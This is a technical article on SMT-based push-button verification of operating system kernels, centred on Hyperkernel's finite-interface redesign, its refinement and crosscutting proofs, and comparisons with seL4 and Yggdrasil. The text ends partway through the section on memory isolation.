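# Push-button SMT-based verification of operating system kernels

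## What a kernel proof shows and what a solver can check

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It allocates memory and processor time to programs and keeps them from interfering with each other. Kernel verification is the attempt to give a machine-checked proof that the kernel's code does this correctly. The idea dates from the 1970s, when the UCLA Secure Unix project finished about 90% of its specification and 20% of its proofs in five person-years. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gave the first full proof for a general-purpose kernel, a small one also named seL4, and most of that proof was written by hand. Push-button verification, which came to kernels in 2017 with a system named Hyperkernel, leaves most of the reasoning to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true.

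### What the kernel protects

Ordinary programs run in an unprivileged mode. The kernel allocates memory in fixed-size blocks, or pages, and keeps a page table for each running program, or process. Whenever a process reads or writes an address, the processor looks up the address in that process's table. If a faulty kernel enters the same page in two processes' tables, each process can read and overwrite the other's data. Neither process can prevent this, and no lower layer of software catches the mistake.

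A sandbox is a confined environment for code that its operator does not trust, such as a web page's scripts, a customer's job on a shared server, or a program that an AI model has just written. Many sandboxes are processes with extra rules that the kernel enforces. The confined code can still make system calls (requests to the kernel) in any order and with any arguments, so a flaw in one path through one call may be enough for it to escape. This is true whoever or whatever wrote the code, but a model can write a great deal of code that perhaps nobody reads before it runs.

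Testing can miss a bug even when it covers every line and branch. The 2010 version of *seL4* gives a one-line example: if x < y, divide x by y; otherwise, divide y by x. Two tests can cover all of this code without revealing that it crashes when x = −1 and y = 0. A proof covers all inputs. While proving their C code, the seL4 team found 144 defects, in addition to 16 found through earlier use. Most were typos and misreadings, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

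### What there is to prove

Kernel code runs when a program makes a system call or causes a fault, or when a device interrupts. The code that responds to these events is called a trap handler, and the proof is structured around these handlers. A kernel state is good if the kernel's data are consistent. If the kernel starts in a good state, and every trap handler that starts in a good state also ends in one, then the kernel stays in good states no matter what programs do between handler runs.

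A state is good if it satisfies the representation invariant. Some of seL4's invariants are simple, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory and that the idle thread is always idle. Others relate distant parts of the kernel. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, and in the first and larger stage of their proof, the invariants took 80% of the effort.

Proving correct behaviour, and not only good order, requires a specification that describes what each handler should do without saying how. Specifications are easy to get wrong, as Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's creators, shows with a sorting function in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). If the specification requires only a list in increasing order that is as long as the input, a function can meet it by ignoring the input's values and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the specification also requires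 every returned number to occur in the input, the function may still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. To rule this out, the specification must also require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input.

Refinement connects the specification to the code. It is a proof that every step of the code matches a step that the specification allows. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, use a standard definition. Let s be a state of the specification, t a state of the code, x the arguments of a call, and I the invariant, and write s ~ t when the two states correspond. Then for each handler, and for all s, t and x:

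```
s ~ t and I(t)   ⇒   spec(s, x) ~ code(t, x) and I(code(t, x))
```

Refinement alone does not stop leaks. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes a specification that lets the kernel set a variable in one program to either 0 or 1. Code that chooses the value according to another program's secret leaks that secret but still satisfies the specification. Noninterference excludes such code by requiring that what one program does cannot change what an isolated program observes. It is defined over two runs. If two kernel states look the same to the isolated program, they must still look the same to it after each advances by one step, even if they differ everywhere else. To prove a version of this for seL4, Klein and colleagues had to change the scheduler, because its choice of what to run next could depend on programs that should have had no influence.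 Their theorem covers little about timing, so a program with a good clock may still learn something.

Every such proof rests on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold. In 2009 Klein and colleagues assumed that the C compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct, and they verified about 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof tool must also be trusted. Klein and colleagues used Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small core checks every step, and a skeptic could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. Nelson and colleagues have to trust all of Z3, their SMT solver.

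### One system call, checked by a solver

Suppose a system call lets the current process take a free page. The process names the page. The handler checks that the page is free, enters it in the process's page table and marks it as taken. Write owns(a, p) for "page p is in process a's page table" and free(p) for "the kernel's records mark p as free". Two conditions make up the invariant, for all processes a and b and all pages p:

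```
owns(a, p) and owns(b, p)   ⇒   a = b
free(p)                     ⇒   not owns(a, p)
```

Let c be the current process and n the page it names. After a successful call, owns′(a, p) is true if owns(a, p) was true before, or if a = c and p = n. The claim that no page gets two owners then means that owns′(a, p) and owns′(b, p) together imply a = b.

A solver searches for values that make a formula true, so to prove a claim, one gives it the claim's negation. Here the solver looks for a, b and p such that owns′(a, p) and owns′(b, p) are both true and a ≠ b, given the invariant before the call and the handler's check. If no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the claim for every state and argument.

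Each of the two owners either had the page already or has just received it. If both had it already, the invariant was broken before the call. If both have just received it, both are c, so a ≠ b is false. What remains is the case where c has just received a page that b already had (or the same with a and b swapped):

```
free(n)                        the handler's check
p = n                          the disputed page is the new one
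free(p) ⇒ not owns(b, p)       the invariant before the call
owns(b, p)                     b already had the page
b ≠ c                          b is a different process
```

Together, free(n) and p = n imply free(p). By the invariant, free(p) implies "not owns(b, p)". This contradicts owns(b, p), so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

Suppose the programmer forgets the check, so that free(n) drops out of the list. The other constraints then have a solution: c = 3, b = 7, n = p = 42, with free(42) false and owns(7, 42) true. This counterexample describes a bug in which process 7 holds page 42, process 3 asks for it, and afterwards both have it. Nelson and colleagues built their verifier to turn such solutions into test cases that specify the kernel's state and the call's arguments.

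A programmer might instead forget to mark page 42 as taken. The claim about two owners would still hold after this call, but the second condition of the invariant would fail because a page that process 3 owns would still count as free. The solver reports this error too, which matters because the next process to ask for page 42 would get it even though process 3 owns it.

### Which formulas always get an answer

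Some kinds of formula are decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always stops with the right answer. Kernel proofs rely mainly on two of these kinds, both of which are quantifier-free, so they contain no "for all" or "there is".

Bit-vectors are fixed-width integers, like those a processor uses. Unlike ordinary integers, they can overflow, which can cause bugs. In signed 32-bit arithmetic, 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ is negative, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories: Introduction and Applications* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2011) shows how this breaks an ordinary binary search. A bit-vector has finitely many values, so solvers usually translate addition and the other operations into Boolean circuits, then check whether some assignment of true or false to finitely many variables satisfies the whole formula, as Moreira explains in *Decidable first order theories and SMT Solvers*. In the worst case, a solver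 could try every assignment.

Uninterpreted functions, such as owns and free above, are constrained only by the rule that equal inputs give equal outputs. They suit kernel data because a formula can represent a table of a million entries as a function from index to value, without listing the entries. The procedure for them, congruence closure, groups terms that must be equal, then merges the groups of f(x) and f(y) whenever x and y are in the same group, until nothing changes. The merging ends because a formula contains finitely many terms. If two terms that the formula requires to be different end up in the same group, the formula is unsatisfiable. For a plain conjunction, the procedure takes polynomial time (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021, *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*).

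Real formulas also contain "or" and "if", which make the solver search through combinations. Satisfiability for true-or-false variables is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in the worst case, though typical cases are often fast. "Decidable" means only that an algorithm can always reach an answer, however long it takes. In practice, Z3 can return "unknown" instead of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", which *SMT Solving*, a guide to the solver, attributes to time and resource limits.

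The page example skipped the step of choosing an instance of the invariant. The invariant begins "for all a and p", but the list of constraints used only the instance about b and p. The choice is easy with four or five names, but a larger formula has many more possible instances, and each can introduce new terms that lead to further instances. No procedure can decide every formula with unrestricted quantifiers. Nelson and colleagues found that even when the quantified formulas are decidable, writing them carelessly could keep the solver from finishing in reasonable time.

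Loops cause a different difficulty. A verifier turns code into a formula by symbolic evaluation, which runs the code on unknown inputs, follows both sides of every branch, and combines the results into one formula for all paths. It handles a loop by unrolling it, writing out the first round, the second, and so on. If nothing bounds the number of rounds, the unrolling never stops, and unbounded recursion has the same problem. A loop over a large table does stop, but the formula grows with the table. The process in the example names its page so that the kernel doesn't have to search for a free one. Hyperkernel's finite interface keeps the number of steps in every operation below a small constant.

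People reason about unbounded loops by induction, finding a statement that is true at the start and that each iteration preserves. Solvers are bad at induction. De Moura and Bjørner's tutorial on Z3, their own solver, has a section headed "You will not get Z3 to prove Inductive facts". Lists and trees, which are common in kernels, cause the same problem because they are naturally described recursively. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atmosphere* that the usual workaround, unrolling the recursion a fixed number of times, cannot cover a structure of unlimited size.

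### Three ways to divide the work

How much a person must write depends on how much of this the solver can take over.

In interactive verification, a person writes the specification, the invariants, and each step of the proof in a proof assistant such as Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). The proof of seL4 was written this way. For the page call, the person would set out the cases and name the part of the invariant needed to prove each one. Interactive proofs can use induction and can handle lists, trees and loops.

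In auto-active verification, developers guide the proof with annotations in the code. They state what each function requires and guarantees, give every loop an invariant, and add hints where the solver cannot complete the proof alone. If the kernel searched for a free page in a loop, the developer would write an invariant such as "every page before position i is taken", and the solver would check that each iteration preserves it. Dafny and Verus both work this way. Verus also uses Rust's type system, through tracked permissions, for part of the reasoning about pointers.

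With push-button verification, people write the specification, the invariants and a statement of how the code's data correspond to the specification's, but no proof steps or loop annotations. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* that the approach limits both the properties and the systems that one can verify, and that it moves the labour from the proof to the design of the interface.

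### What the proofs cost

seL4 is the usual yardstick. Its 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler often appear in later work as "10,000 lines". The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and 9 into language frameworks, proof tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took another 2.2. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25, documentation included, so one should check what a quoted figure covers. Klein and colleagues thought that a second kernel of this kind would need 6 person-years of proof.

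The interactive proof has about 20 lines for each line of code. The early landmark in the auto-active style is *Ironclad Apps* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2014), which verified a kernel, drivers, cryptographic libraries and four applications. According to the Serval paper, this took 3 person-years and 4.8 lines of proof per line of code.

The difference between the proof-to-code ratios of 20:1 and 4.8:1 overstates the gain from automation. Heiser calls the ratio meaningless, and the sorting example shows that a stricter specification requires more proof for the same code. Heiser also cites a 2015 finding by Matichuk and colleagues that the length of an interactive proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. By Heiser's count, seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 of handwritten proof, while Ironclad has 3,500 and 33,000. If the square law held for both, seL4's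 larger specification would explain a factor of about two in the fivefold difference in proof length, leaving a factor of about two and a half for the method and all other differences between a microkernel and a stack of applications. Heiser doubts that automation will soon handle anything as complex as seL4, where almost every part depends on every other and much of the proof concerns global invariants.

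For code that keeps changing, the effort of re-verifying it after each change matters more than that of the first proof, and the seL4 team kept some record of this. Local optimisations were easy to re-verify. A new system call that bundled a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts, address spaces and the page tables of the ARM processor took one and a half to two person-years of proof. The worst case was a change to less than 5% of the code. To speed up communication between programs, the team added a single-use token that lets a program reply to a request. This broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

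## Hyperkernel redesigns Unix system calls for a solver, 2017

Before building a kernel, the University of Washington group behind Hyperkernel tried push-button verification on file systems. Like a kernel, a file system handles requests. Most requests touch only a few blocks of the disk, but the power can fail partway through any request.

### Yggdrasil and crash refinement

*Push-Button Verification of File Systems via Crash Refinement* (Sigurbjarnarson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2016) describes Yggdrasil, a toolkit for writing file systems and proving them correct with Z3. One example is a tiny file system that adds a file in five block writes. The fifth write changes the superblock, the fixed block from which the file system finds everything else, so that it points to a new index. A disk caches recent writes and may store them permanently in any order. If the power fails after the superblock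 is stored permanently but before the index is, the superblock points to garbage. To prevent this, the code must flush the cache between the two writes. Without that flush, the verifier prints a counterexample listing the writes that reached the disk, the write still pending, and the point of the crash.

Ordinary refinement makes no allowance for a crash that stops the code partway. Crash refinement lets both sides crash. Each operation takes an extra input b, a crash schedule made of true-or-false values that record which writes completed and which reached permanent storage. With s, t, x and ~ as in ordinary refinement, and with the invariants left out, the condition is:

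```
for all s, t, x and b there is a b′ such that
s ~ t   ⇒   spec(s, x, b′) ~ recover(code(t, x, b))
```

After a crash and recovery, the disk must therefore match some state that the specification allows. If the specification makes file creation a single transaction, then after a crash the new file is either complete or absent. When nothing crashes, the implementation must still match the specification exactly. Recovery can crash too, so a completed recovery must give the same result no matter how many earlier attempts were interrupted. While writing a verified version of the log from Arrakis, a research operating system, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues found that the original violated this last condition because a second crash during recovery could leave garbage in it.

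The verifier negates the formula, which turns the "there is" into a "for all". A "for all" can be hard for a solver, but b′ is small in practice. Often it is a single value, and Z3 has only two cases to consider, because the specification's transaction either happened or did not.

Automatic proof also lets an optimizer change the code without anyone having to repair a proof or trust the optimizer. The tiny file system at first flushed the cache after every write. The optimizer tried removing each flush and verified the result again, and within three minutes it had removed three of the five.

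Yxv6, the group's full file system, was too complex for Z3 to verify whole, so the group split it into five layers, each with its own specification. The proof of each layer relies on the specification of the layer below, not its code, so the numbers of paths through the layers don't multiply. The group also gave the first version seven separate disks, including one for file data and one for the map of free blocks, so that the solver could easily infer that a change to the map leaves the files alone. Another proof shows that all seven can safely be packed into a single disk. The group wrote 250 lines of specification and five invariants for about 1,500 lines of code.

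Some common operations in Yxv6 still took too many steps, and the group handled them with two techniques that Hyperkernel also uses. Finding a free block can mean reading much of the free map, so the group left the search unverified and verified only a check on its result. If the search returns a block that is in use, the operation fails with an error. Deleting a large file means freeing many blocks, so deletion only moves the file's record to a list of orphans, and a garbage collector frees the blocks later. The group proved that this collection never changes what users of the file system can see.

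Verification takes much longer when operations are larger. One variant of Yxv6 allows at most 10 block writes in a transaction, and Z3 verified all of it in under a minute on one core. A variant that runs faster allows 511 writes, and its proof took 1.6 hours on 24 cores, or about 36 hours on one core.

Nelson and colleagues drew on this experience when they planned their kernel as a set of small trap handlers that each run without interruption. The verifier can then treat each handler separately, without considering how they might interleave, and symbolic evaluation of a small handler produces a formula of limited size. In *Designing Systems for Push-Button Verification*, a talk on both projects, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and Wang (2017) say more strictly that a system call in the kernel should finish in constant time.

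### dup and the finite interface

The group started from xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system. Hyperkernel has 50 trap handlers, which cover processes, virtual memory, file descriptors, devices, scheduling and communication between processes. Many of the corresponding Unix calls contain a loop, and often the call's defined behavior requires it, so a better implementation can't remove it.

The call dup is a simple case. A Unix process refers to its open files by small numbers called file descriptors. Each number identifies a slot in the process's own table, and the slot refers to an entry in a shared table of all processes' open files. Each shared entry has a reference count, the number of slots that refer to it. Suppose slot 0 of one process and one slot of another both refer to file 4, so its count is 2. If the first process calls dup(0), it gets a second descriptor for the same file,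 say 1, and the count rises to 3.

POSIX, the standard that defines Unix system calls, requires the new descriptor to be the lowest unused number. Hyperkernel has the caller name the slot, so the call becomes dup(old, new). For a new slot n, the two versions have to establish the following:

```
POSIX:         empty(n) and full(0) and full(1) and ... and full(n − 1)
Hyperkernel:   empty(n)
```

The POSIX condition gets longer as the table grows, and takes longer to verify. Hyperkernel's handler checks that both descriptor numbers are within the table, that the old slot refers to an open file and that the new slot is empty. If so, it copies the reference and increments the file's reference count and the process's count of open descriptors. Otherwise it returns an error and changes nothing. Nelson and colleagues say that programs rarely need the lowest available number.

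Hyperkernel's definition of a finite interface generalizes this by requiring that each handler's behaviour can be described as a set of traces, or sequences of steps, of bounded length. For the proofs to scale, the bound should be a small constant that doesn't depend on the number of descriptors or pages in the system.

The bound limits how much of the state a handler touches, not how large the state can be. This matters because a solver could verify the POSIX version of dup for a small table by covering every possible table size, but that approach would be hopeless for memory pages, of which there are far more. With a finite interface, the formula for taking a page involves only the page that the caller names and a few related records, however many pages the machine has. Nelson and colleagues raised the maximum number of pages a hundredfold and saw no noticeable increase in verification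 time.

### Allocation, process creation and cleanup

Memory allocation works like dup in that the process names the page it wants. A new process also gets its number without the kernel searching for one. This division of work comes from the exokernels of the 1990s, which left decisions about resources to programs and used the kernel only to protect those resources.

Some Unix calls do too much to be adjusted this way. To create a process, fork finds a free process number and free pages, copies the parent's memory and descriptors, and adds the child to the scheduler. To start a program in that process, exec discards the old page table and loads an executable file from disk into memory. Either call would be hard to specify, let alone verify. Hyperkernel instead has a primitive call that creates a process with just three pages: one for its stack, one for the root of its page table, and one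 for a structure in which the processor keeps its state. Libraries in user space do the copying and loading. They aren't guaranteed to load a program correctly, but a mistake in them affects only the process that uses them.

The memory calls mmap and brk also become library functions. They are built on four primitive calls, one for each step down a four-level page table. Each call takes a free page, records its new type (such as page table or ordinary memory), and links it into the next level. The kernel still checks whether each step is allowed, so a process can't build a page table that gives it access to another process's memory.

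When a process ends, it may leave thousands of pages behind, and a conventional kernel loops through them all to reclaim them. In Hyperkernel, a system call reclaims one page at a time, and user space runs the loop. Any process may reclaim pages from a dead one, so the system needs no special garbage-collection process.

This creates a new risk that the kernel will reuse a dead process's number while pages or descriptors still belong to it, in which case the next process with that number could inherit them. The kernel therefore counts each process's pages, open descriptors and children. It lets other processes remove a dead process only when every count is zero, so user space must first reclaim the pages, close the files and give any children a new parent. The kernel can then check a few counters instead of searching the tables, provided the counters are right. Proving that they are took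 special care because each count summarizes a whole table.

Hyperkernel keeps its records in arrays, which become uninterpreted functions in the formulas. It mostly avoids linked structures but keeps two linked lists, one of free pages and one of processes that are ready to run. The list of free pages is only a suggestion. Processes can read it but can't write to it, and they may ignore it and keep their own records. When a process asks for a page from the list, the kernel still checks the array, so if the list is wrong, the request fails and no page gets two owners.

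So the proof doesn't need to cover the lists, but it also guarantees nothing about them. The free list may omit free pages, and the scheduler may never run some processes. In *Push-Button Verification of Systems Software*, a doctoral thesis reviewing these projects, Sigurbjarnarson (2020) explains that validation can rule out incorrect output but can't guarantee correct output, and would rely on it less in a new version of Yggdrasil. The thesis also describes a leak in Hyperkernel's page allocation. Because processes can see which pages are free, one process can send another a secret bit by taking a page or leaving it. The group therefore couldn't use this design in its next kernel, which it built with Nickel to prevent such leaks.

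Much of the system is outside the kernel, with 10,025 lines of code in user space and 7,419 in the kernel. The file system, ported from xv6, and the network code run as ordinary processes, and neither has a proof. A C library source-compatible with xv6's helped the group port xv6 programs, including the shell.

### Address spaces, interrupts and devices

A conventional kernel shares an address space with the running process, with the process in the lower half and the kernel in the upper half. This makes kernel code hard to reason about, because two addresses in the kernel's half may map to the same physical memory. A write through one pointer can change what the kernel reads through another. To rule this out, the verifier has to follow every pointer through the page table. The kernel also edits page tables as it runs, so its own pointers may start to refer to different memory in the middle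 of a handler.

In Hyperkernel, the kernel's page table is an identity mapping, in which each virtual address equals its physical address. Different virtual addresses therefore always refer to different memory, so the verifier can ignore address translation when reasoning about kernel code. This mapping requires the kernel to have an address space separate from every process's.

Hyperkernel uses processor features meant for virtual machines, Intel's VT-x and AMD's AMD-V, which let a host system run guest systems under their own page tables. Hyperkernel runs as the host and each process runs as a guest, an idea the group took from an earlier system called Dune. A process makes a system call with a hypercall, the instruction a guest uses to call its host.

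The arrangement also shrinks the kernel. A guest can handle most of its own exceptions, so the processor delivers page faults and similar events directly to the process. The kernel takes over only on a "triple fault", when the process's own fault handling has failed.

Handlers must also run without interference, or the verifier would have to account for other changes to the state between any two steps. Hyperkernel therefore uses one processor core and keeps interrupts off while kernel code is running. An interrupt that arrives during a handler waits until the handler finishes.

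Switching off interrupts doesn't stop devices from writing to memory, because a disk controller or network card can write without involving the processor, through direct memory access (DMA). The kernel uses protection hardware to confine these writes to a set region. The verifier assumes that a read from that region can return any value, so it covers anything a device might write without a model of the device.

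### The two abandoned versions

Several researchers worked on Hyperkernel for about a year, mostly trying out designs and ways to verify them. They discarded two earlier versions.

They wrote the original kernel in Rust, hoping its guarantee of memory safety would simplify the proof. In Rust every piece of memory has an owner, and the compiler uses ownership to check that code doesn't misuse memory. That works well when one part of a program passes memory to the next. But a kernel has many entry points, one for each kind of trap, and every handler had to establish ownership of the memory it used, even though only one handler could run at a time. A proof would also have needed a formal account of what Rust code means. The complexity of the type system made that difficult, and other researchers had only begun to work on it. Rust was used again for kernel verification a few years later, with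 Verus.

The replacement was written in C and had a conventional layout, with the kernel in the upper half of the address space. In this version, the verifier had to translate every kernel pointer to a physical address. To avoid this problem, the group looked for hardware that would let the kernel run in a separate address space with an identity mapping, which led them to virtualization.

For the version they kept, Nelson and colleagues went back to xv6 and combined it with Dune's treatment of processes as guests. Dune gives a process direct control of its page tables and uses a second layer of address translation to limit the memory the process can reach. The team found this second layer needlessly complex and slow, so they left it out and had processes change their page tables through system calls.

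### What the redesign costs

Hyperkernel lacks threads, pages shared between processes, Unix file permissions and copy-on-write fork (which delays copying a parent's memory until one of the two processes changes it). These omissions shouldn't all be attributed to the solver, because xv6 lacks the same features. But Hyperkernel does give up xv6's ability to run on several cores. Nelson and colleagues left open whether a finite interface could support any of these features.

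Virtualization adds unproved code because the kernel has to set up the processor's virtual-machine features when it starts. This makes the start-up code, which users must trust without a proof, much larger and more complex.

It also makes system calls slower. Nelson and colleagues compared Hyperkernel with Linux 4.8 on an Intel Core i7-7700K. They timed a system call that does almost nothing, a page fault that the program handles itself, and two tests in which a program repeatedly protects pages and then triggers faults on them. They also ran the unmodified Linux versions of the tests on Hyperkernel through an emulator. The figures are in processor cycles, so lower is better.

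| Test | Linux | Hyperkernel | Linux program on Hyperkernel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimal system call | 125 | 490 | 136 |
| Page fault handled by the program | 2,917 | 615 | 722 |
| Memory protection, test 1 | 637,562 | 459,522 | 519,235 |
| Memory protection, test 2 | 623,062 | 452,611 | 482,596 |

A system call takes 490 cycles on Hyperkernel and 125 on Linux, which makes it about four times slower, though Nelson and colleagues describe it as five times slower. Almost all of the extra time comes from switching between guest and host. On the same processor, a bare hypercall and return took 497 cycles, about as long as the whole system call, while an ordinary system-call instruction and its return took 69. Page faults are nearly five times faster on Hyperkernel, because the Linux kernel must catch the fault before passing it to the program. In the memory protection tests, which depend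 heavily on such faults, Hyperkernel needed over 25% fewer cycles than Linux.

The emulator takes only 136 cycles because it answers this particular call inside the process and never enters the kernel. A call that needs the kernel would still spend time on the switch. Programs that make many small system calls will therefore run slower, while programs that manage their own memory through page faults may run faster. The group didn't measure the speed of large applications, and it describes its file system and network code as placeholders meant to show that the interface is usable.

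The penalty also depends on the processor. On Intel chips, the time for a bare hypercall fell from 961 cycles in 2009 to 497 in 2016, while ordinary system calls stayed at around 70. AMD's 2017 Ryzen took 697 cycles for a hypercall. ARM processors have a separate, more privileged level, with its own address space, for software that manages virtual machines. *Porting Hyperkernel to the ARM Architecture* (Johnson, 2017) describes moving the kernel to this level and running processes one level below, where an operating system would normally run. On a Cortex-A53, a small ARM core, a bare hypercall and a bare system call each took 36 cycles.

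That result covers only the instructions for entering the kernel and returning. A complete call must also save and restore registers, and Johnson left measuring one for later. The port took five person-months and added 3,197 lines of code, but it still lacked most of the user-space software needed for a fuller comparison. Johnson had first tried to run the kernel without page tables, which would have made isolation still easier to verify. On ARM, running without page tables also turns off the data cache, so Johnson went back to an identity mapping.

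Nelson and colleagues didn't expect their approach to scale to an existing kernel that hadn't been redesigned for it. Even seL4, a small kernel designed with proof in mind, lacks a finite interface. To revoke a capability, a token that gives a program access to a resource, seL4 must follow a recursive structure of unlimited size to find every token derived from it. A conventional xv6 kernel did get a proof in 2026, but AI agents wrote that proof. On the seL4 mailing list (2018), Heiser, who had guided the Hyperkernel paper through its final revisions, praised the full automation as an impressive achievement but called Hyperkernel a toy, unlike seL4, which its builders had meant for real use from the start.

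## How Hyperkernel was proved and what the proof covers

Nelson and colleagues proved two theorems about Hyperkernel's 50 trap handlers. The first, the refinement theorem, is that each handler's C code correctly implements its specification. The second, the crosscutting theorem, is that these specifications all preserve a short list of properties, such as that a process can write only to its own pages. The redesigned dup system call, in which the caller chooses the new descriptor slot, is small enough to follow from C code to finished proof.

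### From C code to a formula

Programmers write the specification in Python as a state machine. It consists of a simplified kernel state and, for each handler, a rule for how that state changes. The parts of the state that matter for dup are the current process c, the file that each slot of each process refers to, the number of descriptors that each process has open, and each file's reference count. Numbers are bit-vectors and tables are uninterpreted functions, so the specification is already close to what Z3 accepts. With file(c, n) for the entry in slot n of process c, the rule for dup(old, new) is roughly:

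```
if     old and new are both within the table
       file(c, old) = f, an open file
       file(c, new) is empty
then   file′(c, new) = f
       open′(c)      = open(c) + 1
       refs′(f)      = refs(f) + 1
```

The rule leaves out how the kernel arranges its data in memory. The C code has an array of processes, each with its own array of slots, and an array of files with a counter in each. The handler finds the caller's slots by using a global variable, current, as an index into the array of processes. If current were out of range, the handler would read the wrong memory. A check in every handler would prevent this, but in a correct kernel the check would always pass and waste time. Programmers can instead put the check in the representation invariant, which is an ordinary C function, and the verifier tries to prove that every handler preserves the invariant.

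The verifier works on LLVM IR, the intermediate representation that the LLVM compiler translates C into before producing machine code. The C standard leaves the result of many operations undefined, and compilers use this freedom to make programs faster. LLVM IR has fewer such operations. It is also easier to reason about than x86 assembly because it keeps data types and hides details such as the stack pointer. Working on LLVM IR lets programmers use more of C than earlier kernel proofs allowed, including goto.

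Symbolic evaluation then turns the handler into a formula that gives the final value of each variable in terms of the initial values. In dup, some paths end in an error because a check fails, and the successful path updates the tables.

The verifier adds conditions that exclude undefined behavior, such as that no divisor is zero, so a successful proof also rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer dereferences and division by zero in the handlers. A read from uninitialized memory could return anything, so the verifier represents the result as a new unknown. LLVM IR also has "poison" values, which cause an error only if they reach an operation with side effects. Because LLVM's developers were still debating what these values should mean, the verifier conservatively treats any instruction that produces one as an error.

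The programmer still has to write an equivalence function that states how the C implementation's state corresponds to the specification's state. The function is a list of constraints, such as "the C variable current equals the specification's current process" and "the counter stored with each file equals refs(f)".

### The two theorems and a failed proof

Let s ~ t mean that specification state s and code state t satisfy the equivalence function. Let I be the representation invariant, P the conjunction of the crosscutting properties, and x the arguments of a call. For every handler, and for all s, t and x, the theorems are:

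```
Refinement:     s ~ t and I(t)   ⇒   spec(s, x) ~ code(t, x) and I(code(t, x))
Crosscutting:   P(s)             ⇒   P(spec(s, x))
```

The refinement theorem is the standard condition for refinement, applied to each handler. The crosscutting theorem involves only the specification. If the properties hold in a specification state, they must still hold after any handler's rule changes that state. Because the code's states correspond to the specification's, the properties also hold for the code. Z3 checks each theorem by searching for a counterexample, and the theorem holds if none exists.

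Nelson and colleagues show the counterexample that the verifier produces when the C code for dup fails to raise the file's reference count. In it, process 32 is running, its slot 1 refers to file 1, whose count is 1, and everything else is empty. The process calls dup(1, 0), which should make slot 0 refer to file 1 as well.

| Reference count of file 1 | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---:|---:|
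| Specification | 1 | 2 |
| C code | 1 | 1 |

The two states corresponded before the call but not after it, so the refinement theorem fails. The verifier prints the starting state, the arguments and the violated constraint. In a running kernel, this bug could make a file's reference count reach zero while a slot still referred to the file. If the programmer instead forgets to check that `old` is within the table, the verifier prints a stack trace and a value of `old` that makes the handler read outside the table.

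A programmer might forget to update the count in both the specification and the code. The refinement theorem would still hold, because the two would agree. This is why Sigurbjarnarson says that verification, in the abstract, only shows specification and code to be "equally buggy". The crosscutting theorem would fail, however, because two slots would refer to a file with a count of 1. People can also review a property such as "if a file's count is zero, no slot refers to it" more easily than 50 separate rules.

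At first, each counterexample contained the whole kernel state, with all its tables, and was often too big to inspect by hand, so the group made the verifier shrink the state and highlight the condition that failed. When a crosscutting property failed, Z3 sometimes produced no counterexample because the smallest one was too large. The group then temporarily lowered limits such as the maximum number of processes or pages, and the resulting small counterexamples were enough to find and fix the bugs.

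### Ownership and reference counts without counting

The formulas for the refinement theorem consist largely of bit-vectors and uninterpreted functions without quantifiers. Crosscutting properties need universal quantifiers ("for all"), so Nelson and colleagues had to phrase two common kinds of property carefully to keep the Z3 solver from searching endlessly.

One kind is exclusive ownership. Each process, for example, must have its own page-table root, the page where the processor starts when it looks up an address. Let root(a) be that page for process a. The obvious formula compares every pair of processes, while the group's version uses an inverse function, owner, which maps a page back to a process:

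```
Obvious:        for all a and b:   root(a) = root(b)   ⇒   a = b
With inverse:   for all a:         owner(root(a)) = a
```

The version with the inverse implies the obvious one, because applying owner to both sides of root(a) = root(b) gives a = b. The inverse version has only one quantified variable, so the solver has no pairs to enumerate. It usually requires no addition to the specification, which already contains a map from each page to its owner.

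Reference counts are harder because the property concerns the size of a set: a file's count must equal the number of slots that refer to it. Adding up all the slots would give a formula that grows with the table. The group instead relied on the fact that a count is right exactly when one can list all the slots in an order such that the first refs(f) of them refer to file f and the others don't. Let order(i) be the slot at position i in the list for f, counting from 0:

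```
for every position i:
    file(order(i)) = f   ⇒   i < refs(f)
    file(order(i)) ≠ f   ⇒   i ≥ refs(f)
```

The list must contain every slot exactly once. The group enforces this with another inverse function, which maps each slot back to its position in the list.

For example, a system might have three descriptors, A, B and C, and one file, f. At first only A refers to f, so the count is 1, and the order A, B, C works. Then a dup call makes C refer to f too, and the count rises to 2.

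| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Count | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Before dup | A → f | B | C | 1 | holds |
| After dup, same order | A → f | B | C → f | 2 | fails |
| After dup, B and C swapped | A → f | C → f | B | 2 | holds |

If the count had stayed at 1, no order would work, because A and C would both have to be at position 0. If it had risen to 3, B would have to refer to f.

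A single swap is enough, however long the table is. The slot that gained a reference changes places with the slot at the position equal to the old count. The specification's operation for raising a count takes the new descriptor as an extra argument to identify the slot to move. A library hides this from the programmer, who only declares that a table is a reference count.

The same encoding covers the counts that the kernel checks before it removes a dead process. Nelson and colleagues proved that each process's count of children equals the number of processes that have it as their parent, and that no process has a free process number as its parent. Similar properties for other resources a process can own ensure that the kernel doesn't lose track of them when it reuses a process number.

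### From page tables to memory isolation

The most important crosscutting property is memory isolation, which the group built up from two smaller facts about page tables:

```
Root:    the page-table root of process a belongs only to a
Entry:   each writable entry in a page-table page of a
         leads to a page that belongs only to a
```

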